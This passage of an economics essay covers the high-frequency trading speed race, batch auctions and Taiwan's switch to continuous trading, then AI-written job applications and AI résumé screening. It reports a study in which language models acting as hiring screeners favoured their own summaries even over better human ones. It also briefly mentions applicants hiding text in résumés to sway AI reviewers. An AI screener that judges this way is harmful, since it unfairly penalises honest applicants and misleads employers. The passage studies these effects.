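*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) got around this by using the London Stock Exchange's messages, including the error messages it sends to participants whose attempts fail. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain them. The roughly 2.2 billion messages cover the exchange's 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants go after the same share at the same price, with at least one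 succeeding and at least one failing, all within a window that averaged 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never exceeded 500.

For the average company in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, they found 537 races per day, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have been that close together. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. At these speeds, the exchange's own equipment sometimes decides the result, and in about 4% of races the winning message had reached the exchange slightly after the losing one. A day's races in one share lasted about 0.04 seconds in total, but races accounted for 22% of the value traded in FTSE 100 shares.

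Six firms won 82% of the races and were also among the losers in most of them, since they were usually racing each other. The next table divides the value traded in races by who took the stale price and who had posted it.

| Who had posted the price | Taken by the top six firms | Taken by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| The top six firms | 32% | 11% |
| Everyone else | 48% | 10% |

Nearly half of the trading in races thus consisted of the top six firms taking prices posted by slower participants. Four of the six specialised in this and traded five times as much in races by taking prices as by posting them. The other two were also important market makers. The top six lost almost as much as everyone else on the posted prices that snipers reached, so speed didn't protect them completely. But they tried to cancel about 35% of the time, compared with under 8% for the others. The authors suspect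 that slower firms usually learn their price is stale only when the exchange tells them somebody has taken it.

An average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races when measured one second later. These sums matter because there are so many races. An investor who trades £10,000 of shares outside the races pays a half-spread of just over £3, of which about 53 pence covers losses from latency arbitrage. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

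That estimate depends heavily on how long a race is allowed to last. With a window of 50 microseconds, the saving is 7%, and with 3 milliseconds it is 42%. A short window misses races between firms with less advanced equipment, and even a long one misses firms that could see they were too late and sent no message. A long window also makes it more plausible that the winner simply understood the news before the others did. The middle figure looks reasonable, but the uncertainty is large.

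Applied to share trading worldwide, the results imply a prize of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks in one country. It doesn't allow for differences between markets, and it leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, where related prices also create many races. The amount wasted may be less than the prize. Firms in the penny example spend the entire prize on speed, but when six firms win most of the races, they may be able to keep some of it as profit.

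The paper opens by quoting Michael Lewis, who says in *Flash Boys* that the market is rigged, and a lobbyist for high-frequency traders, who calls widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views. A cost of 53 pence per £10,000 is small enough for a household saving for retirement to ignore, but not for a pension fund that trades billions. The firms that win the races also have a strong reason to defend the present rules.

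### Buying speed for protection

In the model by Budish and his co-authors, speed is useful only for winning races, and investors can only pay the half-spread. In *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, by Biais, Foucault and Moinas, investing institutions can buy speed themselves, and it also has a real benefit for them. When a share trades on many venues, a fast connection helps an institution find the best price before it disappears. But fast institutions also see market information first, so everyone who trades with them risks getting a bad deal. An institution deciding whether to buy speed counts its own benefit and ignores this harm to others, so too many buy it.

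The harm can fall more heavily on slow institutions than on fast ones. Each institution that buys speed then makes it more costly for the rest to stay slow, so the choices are strategic complements. In an earlier version of the paper, Biais and colleagues describe waves of investment in which institutions buy fast technology "just to keep up with the others". Slides for a related presentation, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2020), show that the same market can then settle with nobody fast or with everybody fast, and that any mixture is unstable. The job applicants at a cost of 0.5 were in the same position, except that in this model the wave can start without an abuser.

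The choice of remedy depends on the benefit of speed. Biais and colleagues find that banning fast trading is worse than having one market that admits fast traders and another that excludes them. In their model, the best option is a single market with a tax on investment in speed, set to reflect the harm to others.

In the penny example, where speed has no benefit, suppose such a tax adds 1.5 pence to each firm's cost of 3 pence. Only two firms can then cover their costs, so wasteful spending on equipment falls by a third, from 9 pence to 6, and the government collects the other 3. Investors still pay a half-spread of 1 penny because a stale price is as profitable as before, so they benefit only if the government spends the revenue on something they value.

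Traders also spend to keep up when they compete on predictions instead of reaction times. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models investors who all use similar AI to forecast returns, and finds that once everyone has adopted it, their combined advantage is zero despite heavy spending. The evidence comes from theory and simulations, not from the records of actual funds.

### How much cheaper trading owes to the race

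Trading became much cheaper as markets automated. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading generally improves liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price. Aquilina and colleagues, who are critical of the race for speed, agree that automation brought clear improvements overall. Defenders of high-frequency trading can reasonably question why anyone would interfere with a system that produced these gains.

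The timing suggests that most of the fall in trading costs didn't depend on the race for speed. Aquilina and colleagues note that costs appear to have fallen mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In 2005, a typical opportunity between Chicago and New York still lasted 97 milliseconds, and the expensive work of cutting that to 7 milliseconds, and later to microseconds, came after most of the savings. A computer that updates its prices ten times a second already does the work of a large room of people, and an investor who plans to hold a share for ten years gains almost nothing from a thousand updates a second.

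Costs can also fall while the race for speed remains wasteful. Suppose a human market maker needs 4 pence per trade to cover staff, faces no sniping and charges a half-spread of 4 pence. Software reduces the cost per trade to 0.5 pence but exposes the market maker to snipers. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the half-spread is then 1.45 pence, because 9 × (1.45 − 0.5) equals 10 − 1.45. Investors pay nearly two-thirds less than before, but still almost three times the 0.5 pence they would pay without sniping. Budish and his co-authors argue only that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they have widened over time.

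The timing isn't conclusive, because costs might have risen again after 2005 if firms had stopped investing. Some of the firms that snipe also provide prices to investors. In London, the two market makers among the top six had posted 31% of the value traded in races. If they lost their income from sniping, they might invest less in the systems they use for both jobs. The estimated saving of 17% assumes that market makers' other costs and profits don't change.

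### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and his co-authors proposed ending the race by changing the exchange's rule. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a second or a tenth of a second, and clears them together at one price. Orders that arrive at different times within the interval count equally.

This removes the incentive to be fast in two ways. Suppose auctions take place once a second, and one firm is a millisecond faster than the market maker. If news arrives halfway through the interval, both have time to react, and the market maker cancels its stale offer. Speed helps only if the news arrives so close to the end that the faster firm can respond and the market maker can't, which happens about one time in a thousand. The expected prize drops from 9 pence to about 0.009 pence, so nobody would pay 3 pence for a chance at it.

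The other effect comes from competition between the snipers. If a stale offer to sell at 1,001 pence does remain in the auction, and several firms know the share is now worth 1,010, they have to compete on price instead of speed. They bid the price up towards 1,010, so the gain goes to the seller.

Auctions may also make markets more stable. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues pointed out that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. Auctions give the exchange and its customers time to process one set of results before the next. They also reduce the temptation to skip error checks to save time, which matters after accidents such as the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

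Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) sets out a large market maker's objections to batch auctions. Traders can't see firm prices before they submit an order, and they have to wait for the auction to learn whether it has gone through. When one side wants to trade more shares at the auction price than the other side can match, the exchange has to ration them without using arrival times. If it fills the same fraction of every order, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want. Someone who needs 100 shares and expects to receive a tenth of any order might ask for 1,000. Inflated orders would then replace the race for speed, unless traders feared receiving everything they asked for.

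A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange keeps continuous trading but delays some messages. Delaying every message equally achieves little, because the messages still arrive in the same order, so the delay has to favour posted prices. The exchange can delay only the orders that would take a posted price, which gives market makers time to cancel. It can also delay all incoming messages but update certain orders itself immediately, as the American exchange IEX does with a delay of 350 microseconds.

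The London data give some idea of how long a delay would need to be. The winner beat the first loser by less than 46 microseconds in half of all races, and by less than about 200 in nine in ten, but these were mostly gaps between rival snipers. When firms outside the top six tried to cancel, about 86% of their attempts came within 3 milliseconds of the start of the race. A delay of that length would let many of them cancel in time. But most of these firms did not try to cancel, and nobody knows how many would have tried if they had had a chance of succeeding.

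If an exchange delays only the orders that take a price, a market maker that sees an investor buying on another exchange can withdraw its offers before the rest of the investor's order arrives. Its posted prices then look better than the prices investors can get. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved IEX in 2016, but in 2020 it rejected a plan by Cboe, another exchange operator, to slow down only those who take prices, because Cboe hadn't shown that the plan would not discriminate unfairly. The futures regulator had allowed a similar delay for some gold and silver contracts in 2019.

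### Taiwan gives up its auctions

The best real test of batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which abandoned them. It had held an auction every five seconds since 2014 and was the only major market to do so throughout the trading day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. On 23 March 2020 it switched to continuous trading. The exchange expected this to be more efficient and to give traders more information before they traded, the Taipei Times (2020) reported.

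Two studies of the change reached opposite conclusions about costs. One is an academic paper, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021), and the other is the paper by Citadel Securities, which earns its money in continuous markets.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares studied | 100 largest companies | All listed companies |
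| Comparison market | South Korea | Hong Kong |
| Measure of trading cost | Distance of traded prices from the midpoint between the best offers | Size of price movements over two minutes |
| Cost under continuous trading | Higher | Lower |
| Volume under continuous trading | Higher | Higher |

Indriawan and colleagues found that market makers lost considerably more to better-informed or faster traders after the change, as the theory predicts. The other part of the half-spread, which covers market makers' remaining costs and profit, shrank. For frequently traded shares, the increase in losses was larger than this reduction, so trading became more expensive. For the least traded third of the sample, the two changes cancelled out. This partly supports the defenders of continuous trading, because it suggests that auctions have costs that the simple model leaves out.

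Citadel Securities' measure of cost is less convincing. An auction market has no continuously quoted spread, so the company used short-term price movements as a substitute. But prices also move because of news, and the change took place at the start of the pandemic. The comparison with Hong Kong only partly corrects for this, and the company overstates what it shows. It reports 15% more volume in Taiwan because trading grew by 95% there and by 80% in Hong Kong, but if Taiwan had grown at Hong Kong's rate, its volume would have been only about 8% lower. The company also found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, which matters for institutions that trade in large amounts. This increase is harder to attribute to news or the pandemic, since Hong Kong had no similar one.

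Indriawan and colleagues also had to estimate auction spreads, using the orders left over after each auction, but their estimate comes closer to what a trader pays. They got the same results for periods further from March 2020. Their study is therefore the better guide to costs, though it covers a single event in one country, and the exchange introduced new order types at the same time. A five-second interval is also far longer than the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues consider possible.

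Taiwan also provides some evidence on whether sniping makes prices more accurate. Indriawan and colleagues used several standard measures of how well prices reflect information, and after the change some improved, some got worse, and others stayed the same. If continuous trading doesn't clearly produce more accurate prices than an auction every five seconds, trading a few microseconds faster is unlikely to benefit anyone outside the race much.

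### Why exchanges keep the race going

An exchange could adopt batch auctions without waiting for a regulator, but it has little reason to. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, and snipers trade a lot. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably caused the increase in Taiwan's volume, and they use this to explain why other exchanges have been reluctant to change. Exchanges also sell trading firms direct data feeds and space next to the exchange's computers, which are worth more to firms that are racing each other.

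Stock exchanges therefore profit from the race for speed, much as ad exchanges take a share of what advertisers pay for bot traffic. But stock exchanges are better placed to stop the race than ad exchanges are to stop bots, because they don't have to tell good orders from bad ones. An auction only removes the reward for arriving first, and it applies the same rules to a sniper and a pension fund, so it has no false positives, unlike a spam filter or bot detector.

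In March 2021, Cboe got permission to run periodic auctions on BYX, one of its smaller American share exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Indriawan and colleagues warn that such a mixed market may not be a fair test, because different kinds of traders may choose different venues. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-frequency trading, but as of 2021 Aquilina and colleagues saw no broad agreement on what to do about it. They recommended that regulators start by collecting the exchanges' error messages, which most didn't keep, because the losers of a race don't appear in any other records.

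## The written job application loses its value as evidence, from 2022

Employers have to tell applicants apart, whereas a stock exchange can treat all orders alike because one investor's money is as good as another's. Tailored applications used to help employers do this. A letter that addressed the details of a vacancy showed that the applicant had read the advertisement and wanted the job enough to spend time on it. People who understood the work could write such a letter fairly quickly, while those who didn't had to struggle or send the same general letter to everyone. The effort that tailoring took, even if only a couple of minutes, therefore made it useful evidence about an applicant.

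### What two minutes of writing were worth

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert measured how much employers relied on tailoring at Freelancer.com, where people hire remote workers for small jobs. Applicants submit a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants applied an average of a minute and a half after opening the advertisement.

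Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. Five questions, which counted double, were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was almost a copy of another one by the same person. The final scale ran from 0 to 18.

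Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $150. This comparison adjusts for the applicant's reputation, country and time of arrival. Employers were paying specifically for tailoring. The four general questions had no detectable effect on hiring, presumably because an applicant could polish one letter and send it to every employer.

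Employers had good reason to care, because the same worker scored higher when they took longer over a proposal, and workers who took longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave many of its paying members a tool that writes a proposal in one click. By spring 2024, proposals from this tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the average before ChatGPT.

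| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Value to employers of a reputation one standard deviation higher | $28 | $46 |
| Score predicts a five-star result | Yes | No |

Proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before, but they no longer helped predict who would do the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that had taken longer scored lower.

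### A simulated market without written signals

These comparisons can't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, because other things also changed after 2022, including how much of the coding AI could do. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it without written proposals. Their main results come from this simulation, not from observed hires. In it, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, and total surplus, the combined benefit to workers and employers, falls by 1%.

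Surplus falls very little compared with how much the choice of who gets hired changes. Suppose an able worker would do work worth $150 to the employer and would accept no less than $60, while a less able worker would do work worth $110 and would accept $25. If the employer hires the less able worker, the surplus falls only from $90 to $85, but the able worker loses the job. In the simulation, employers gain very slightly because they pay less for the weaker workers. Workers as a group lose 4%, even though they no longer spend any time on proposals.

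The model estimates ability indirectly, largely from the effort people put into their proposals. If some people tailored their proposals carefully because they were short of work, the model overstates how much merit the market loses. Five-star ratings support the estimates, but only people who got hired have ratings.

The simulation also removes written evidence completely, whereas real employers still valued tailoring at $15 in 2024, and it doesn't let employers hold more interviews or set a test instead. Both limits mean it is probably close to a worst case for this website. Winning bids fell by about 5% after ChatGPT's release, from $113 to $108, but bids in general fell almost as much, so the drop is only weak evidence for the model.

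### How a minority devalues everyone's letters

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, the economists Cui, Dias and Ye studied the launch of the same writing tool, using 5.5 million applications in two fields over eight months of 2023. Members on the more expensive plans all got access on the same day and members on cheaper plans got none, so the economists compared how the two groups' results changed. They measured tailoring by how much the letter's wording overlapped with the advertisement's.

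Using the tool raised the chance of a callback (a private chat with the employer) by 3.6 percentage points from about 7%, an increase of about half, though the estimate is only weakly significant. The benefit of having access faded after two months. The letters were still just as tailored, so employers may have learned to recognise them. Some of the gain also came at the expense of workers without the tool who were competing for the same jobs.

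After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link with job offers by 79%. Only 17% of applications used the tool, although ChatGPT may have written some of the others.

A minority can have this much effect because employers can't see who used AI. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and half are suitable. Without AI, 30 of the suitable applicants and 5 of the unsuitable ones send a tailored letter, so 86% of tailored letters come from suitable people. The other 65 applicants send a general letter. If a fifth of them, 13 people, use AI to tailor their letters instead, 34 suitable and 14 unsuitable applicants send tailored letters, and the share from suitable people drops to 71%. Employers now have less reason to believe the 30 suitable people who wrote their own letters, even though those people haven't changed anything. If everyone sends a tailored letter,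 the share is 50%, the same as with no letters at all.

### When AI makes applicants easier to judge

AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whom it helps most. Suppose an expert's letter would earn 7 points out of 10 and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, and ordinary differences in writing can easily hide it. If AI instead adds 3 points to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 5.

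In 2023, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested this with 343 people who wrote either job applications or start-up pitches (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026). Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. These evaluators knew which texts were written with ChatGPT.

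ChatGPT improved the texts and made them more similar, and the evaluators' errors increased by 4–9%. The evaluators also offered 6–9% more for further evidence, such as a background check. The increase in errors is not very robust, since on the simplest measure, the average squared error, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, errors fell by roughly as much as they rose for the others, though only one of the two measures of accuracy showed this clearly. Cowgill and his co-authors suggest that experts in these countries know the English terms of their field, so they can get more out of ChatGPT than novices, who know neither the language nor the subject well. An employer who hires internationally may learn more from an AI-assisted letter than from one in halting English.

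The experiment also suggests that written pitches were weak evidence to begin with, at least from strangers recruited online. Across all the texts, with and without ChatGPT, evaluators put the probability that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of the experts' texts and 32% of the novices'. At Freelancer.com, where tailoring had been more useful, the weakest writers gained most from the tool, which makes applicants harder to tell apart.

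### Why there are so many applications

Employers elsewhere also receive far more applications than they used to. *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications to employers that use Ashby, a recruiting platform. These employers received 291 applications per hire in early 2026, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. *The Hire Standard* (Greenhouse, 2026) reports 194 applications per hire for American employers in the first eight months of 2026. *Job Seekers* (Jackson, 2025) reports that people were submitting 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn by mid-2025, 45% more than a year earlier.

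Applications per hire is an awkward measure of flooding, because it also rises when employers hire fewer people. Greenhouse's figure fell from 249 in January 2026 to 199 in August because hiring picked up, while the number of applications stayed flat. The figure also counts applications for the third of openings in Greenhouse's data that closed without a hire. Some of these jobs may never have been real. According to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026), employers aren't actively trying to fill about a fifth of the jobs they post.

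Figures from Gem, another recruiting platform, give a rough idea of how much the weak job market contributes to the rise in applications per hire. *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* (2026) says that each recruiter handles 93% more applications than in 2021, that recruiting teams are 14% smaller and that hiring is 30% lower. If all three figures describe the same employers, total applications rose by about two-thirds, and applications per hire rose to 2.4 times their 2021 level. With the same number of applications and hiring at its 2021 level, they would have risen to only 1.7 times. The World Economic Forum (2026) attributes the worldwide slowdown in hiring largely to economic uncertainty and monetary policy, not to AI.

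AI doesn't explain all of the remaining increase either. Ashby's figures were already rising in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One-click applying, in which a job site sends a stored résumé to an employer, needs no language model. In 2025 a growing share of people who clicked on a job advertisement went on to apply, according to HRTech Edge's *Appcast's 2026 Recruitment Marketing Benchmark Report Exposes a Low-Hire, Low-Fire Talent Market* (2026). Easier forms, AI and desperation could each explain that rise.

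On Freelancer.com, applications per coding job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. The number of different applicants per job posted rose by 76%, while the average applicant sent only 23% more applications, so most of the increase came from additional people. AI may have attracted some of them by making it easier to write in English. Even so, the evidence that AI caused the increase is much weaker than the evidence that it changed an application's value as evidence.

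### Whether honest applicants have to automate

Many applicants use AI, but that doesn't mean they have to. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) cites a report that 65% of job seekers use it in their search. At Freelancer.com, 62% of workers with access to the writing tool tried it, but 39% of those who tried it used it for fewer than a tenth of their applications.

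The pressure to use AI for the letter itself weakens as more people use it, whereas with strategic complements it would grow. In the example with 100 applicants, a general letter comes from a suitable person 31% of the time. A tailored letter has an advantage of 55 percentage points over it when everyone writes by hand, 40 points once 13 people use AI, and 19 points when almost everybody does. People who used to send general letters still switch, because a 19-point advantage easily justifies a click. They would have switched even if nobody else had, so this is ordinary adoption of an easy tool rather than defensive adoption.

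People who already wrote tailored letters lose when others use AI. Because their letters were already tailored, using AI themselves can save them writing time but can't recover the loss.

Defensive adoption is more plausible when it comes to the number of applications a person has to send. In Ashby's data, 7–8% of applications led to an interview in 2021, and about 4% do now. At 7.5%, ten applications gave a 54% chance of at least one interview. At 4.2%, ten give a 35% chance, and it takes 18 to get back to 54%. The extra applications are a burden, but a person can send 18 by hand. Careful applicants may need fewer, because the average now includes many hopeless applications that hardly compete with theirs.

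Sending applications in bulk seems to lower each one's chance of success. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, workers submitted more than three-quarters of their AI-written letters within a minute of requesting them. When a worker spent 3.5 minutes longer than usual editing a letter, the chance of a job offer was about 0.9% instead of 0.6%. The extra editing may not have caused the difference, since people probably take more care over jobs that suit them.

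But bulk applying can still be the better strategy. Even if the editing caused the whole improvement, a worker could use those 3.5 minutes to send three more quick applications, for a combined chance of about 2.4%. Careful editing is the better strategy only when suitable jobs run out or something limits the number of applications. Freelancer.com allowed free members 6 applications a month, and its cheapest plan with the writing tool allowed 100 for $8.95. A worker who uses all 100 can improve their chances only by making each application better. The plan's price of about 9 cents per application resembles the charges that people once proposed for email, but it was evidently too low to keep the number of applications down.

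### Reputation and the problem of the first job

As letters lost their value on Freelancer.com, employers relied more on workers' past jobs and reviews. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value of a better reputation rose from $28 to $46. *Signaling in the Age of AI* found a much smaller shift in the first five months after the tool's launch. A worker's position in the website's ranking, which depends on past reviews, became about 5% more important for getting a callback but no more important for getting an offer. Employers seem to have coped, since the share of jobs they filled didn't change noticeably.

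Relying on past reviews is hard on newcomers, who have none. In Galdin and Silbert's model, a first job was already so valuable that more than a quarter of applicants would have paid to be hired, probably to build a reputation. Neither study measured how much newcomers lost. Newcomers' share of applications to coding jobs rose from 13% to 21% after ChatGPT, and their share of the applications that employers probably looked at rose from 8% to 15%. Employers were therefore not ignoring them more than before, though an application that is looked at is still far from certain to lead to a job.

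Evidence is mixed on whether conventional hiring is returning to personal connections, as people often expect. Referrals fell to about 17% of hires in Ashby's data by early 2026, while direct applications rose from 38% to 52%. But when employers approach candidates themselves, they seem to be returning to people they already know of. Gem's *Benchmarks Report 2026* (2026) found that 46% of people hired this way were already in the employer's records, up from 26% in 2021.

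Some employers have stopped advertising widely. The Markup, a news organisation, received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of posting an engineering job. Many of the answers followed the same four-sentence pattern, and one applicant claimed to have built The Markup's own website. In less than a day, The Markup removed the advertisement from three large job boards and relied on its own outreach instead. This takes the employer little effort, but it produces false positives on a large scale because it shuts out honest strangers along with the fakes.

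Interviews and tests give strangers a better chance, but they take more of the employer's time. Ashby's customers now spend about 23 hours interviewing for each technical hire, up from 18 in 2021. AI is probably not the main reason, because most of the increase came in 2022. In the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests paying someone to do the first tenth of a job before offering them the rest. On a $100 job, that would cost the employer $10 per candidate, and a newcomer without reviews could get a chance. Applicants might use AI for the trial too, but the employer would at least be judging the kind of work they will pay for.

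## Machines that screen applicants, from 2024

Interviews and paid trials can replace some of the evidence that letters used to provide, but no recruiter can interview hundreds of people for one job. Many employers have therefore automated more of the screening. In a 2025 survey by Greenhouse, 70% of hiring managers trusted AI to make faster and better hiring decisions, while 8% of job seekers called it fair.

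### What employers automate

Ranking software orders applications by how well they seem to suit the job. Older versions mostly matched keywords, whereas a language model can assess the whole document. Applicants write for the ranking, much as publishers write for search engines. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of employers in the UK and Ireland had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have, and 25% had seen résumés with hidden text meant for AI reviewers. Nearly half of American job seekers also apply to more positions just to get past automated filters, according to HR Dive.

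Recruiters try to remove AI-written applications, either with detection software or by judging the text themselves. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them fake, and rejects any that a detector flags. If the detector flags 95% of the fakes and 10% of the real applicants, it flags about 48 fakes and 95 real people, so two-thirds of the rejected applications come from real people. The share of real applicants flagged could easily be higher than 10%, because most job seekers use AI somewhere in their search, and a real, suitable applicant may send a letter written by AI.

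Software that ranks applications and software that detects AI writing can push applicants in opposite directions. In November 2026, Cawley's *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* reported that applicants were rewriting their applications to get past AI readers. The same month, Cawley's *Neither side thinks hiring is working* reported that young job seekers were rewriting theirs because they worried about sounding like AI.

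Identity checks test only whether the applicant is a real person, without judging the text. HR Dive reports that 18% of American hiring managers had dealt with deepfakes, and that 32% had caught or suspected fake voices or backgrounds. Like email authentication, an identity check doesn't show that somebody is honest or suitable. It stops one person from posing as fifty, but real people can still apply everywhere unless somebody also limits applications per person. Honest applicants have to show a document or turn up, a small burden that adds up if they apply for eighteen jobs.

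The last step employers automate is the interview, in which a voice agent questions the applicant. About 41% of the employers in Kitson's article already use such interviews. Some applicants refuse to take part, and others read out AI-written answers.

### Models that favour machine-written résumés

Self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equally good text by others, can matter when the model ranks résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested it with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had several language models write a new one from the rest, at a typical human length. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one.

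Xu and colleagues measured bias as the difference between how often a model picked its own text and how often it picked the other. A bias of 82% means that the model picked its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, with biases between 26% and 98%. Some of this could reflect differences in quality, since a model may write a clearer summary than a job seeker. After adjusting for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and closeness to the rest of the résumé, the researchers still found a bias of 67% to 82% in the five larger models. They also compared three large models with human judges, and all three consistently chose their own summaries even where the judges thought the human version was better. That check was small, with three people rating 30 pairs for each comparison.

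The evidence that models favour their own text over another model's is much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 did so fairly consistently, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. Measured against human judgments, none of these differences was statistically significant. The models may mostly favour a polished style that they share. If so, an applicant would get much of the advantage from any good model, without having to guess which one the employer uses.

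The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the labs have since replaced them several times. The bias was larger in larger models, so there is no obvious reason for newer models to lack it. The 2026 product-ranking experiment by Kong and colleagues suggests that newer models still respond strongly to wording, though the most effective wording varies by model. That experiment tested rewriting optimized for models, not self-preference in hiring, so employers would have to test a current screening tool to know whether it has this bias.

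### Why the bias is enough to make honest applicants use AI

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, the model chose four of ten résumés for interview. The ten were two versions each of five people's résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the screening model. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If the 60% is a relative increase, those versions had about a 49% chance of being shortlisted, compared with about 31% for the versions with a human summary.

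Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 interviews, and a machine-written summary makes a person 1.6 times as likely to get one. If everyone writes by hand, each has a 20% chance, and the first person to use AI raises theirs to 32%. Once half of them use it, the chances are 25% with AI and 15% without. The last person to write by hand has a 12.5% chance, and could get back to 20% by using AI too.

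Using AI therefore helps an applicant whatever the others do. The pressure comes from the employer's software alone, since nobody in this example has lied, exaggerated or sent an extra application. This is still defensive adoption, because the employer's automation puts applicants who write by hand at a disadvantage. When everyone has switched, each applicant is back at 20%, and the employer has learned nothing about any of them. Greenhouse's 2025 report suggested that job seekers may see their use of AI as "leveling the playing field", as Fortune (2025) put it, and they would be right if the screener is biased.

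The advantage in real hiring is probably smaller than in the simulation. The models judged only the summaries, without a particular job in mind, and the competing versions described the same people. A screener that reads the whole résumé has better grounds for choosing than style when one applicant has ten years of relevant experience and another has none.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, with these effects on the bias against human text:

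| | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore who wrote the text | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote may be less effective than it looks. Adding two judges who flipped coins would halve the large model's bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, because they would outvote it a quarter of the time. But they would also halve its ability to recognise a better applicant, which a remedy has to preserve. Employers could also leave the summary out of the ranking and have software compare only checkable facts, such as licences and years of experience.

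### How unequal skill makes reports useless

An unbiased screener would still face applicants who differ in how well they can inflate an application. Qian and Yu found that reports such as cover letters lose value as this skill varies more among applicants. In their model, the employer sees each applicant's record but not a hidden quality that also matters for the job. Skill at inflating reports doesn't affect the work. The employer announces how it will use records and reports, and applicants then decide what to submit.

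An honest report costs nothing, and the effort of inflating one grows with the exaggeration and shrinks with skill. One cost formula that fits the model, with the job's value to the applicant set at 1, is

Effort = ((report − hidden quality) / skill)²

An applicant will report at most their hidden quality plus their skill, because exaggerating further would take more effort than the job is worth.

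Suppose an employer will hire half of a group of applicants with identical records. Half of the applicants are good, with a hidden quality of 6, and the other half are weaker, with a hidden quality of 4. Skill varies evenly over the same range in both groups. If that range is 1 to 3, the highest report a good applicant will make is between 7 and 9, and the highest a weaker one will make is between 5 and 7, so requiring a report of 7 separates them perfectly. The table compares this case with two ways AI might raise applicants' skill.

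| Range of skill | Report required | Good applicants among those hired | Average effort of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 100% | 0.33 |
| 19 to 21 | 25 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 1 to 21 | 16 | 55% | 0.52 |

If AI helps everyone equally, as in the middle row, the employer can raise the requirement and still tell applicants apart, but the applicants work much harder for the same jobs. If it helps some people far more than others, a high report mostly reflects skill at producing reports. In the bottom row, 55 of 100 hires are good, compared with 50 under a lottery, and the applicants put in effort worth 52 jobs. That is worthwhile for society only if the difference in value between a good hire and a weaker one is more than ten times what the job is worth to the person who gets it.

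A cleverer rule can't avoid this. Suppose a good applicant has a skill of 5 and a weaker one has 15. If a rule gave the good applicant a much better chance, the weaker one could easily copy the report. With the formula above, the good applicant's chance can exceed the weaker one's by at most (2/10)², or 4 percentage points, where 2 is the gap in quality and 10 is the gap in skill. As skill varies more, large gaps become typical, so good and weaker applicants with the same record have almost the same chance on average. Hiring on records alone then works nearly as well as any rule that uses reports.

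### Two tracks, and the effort they save

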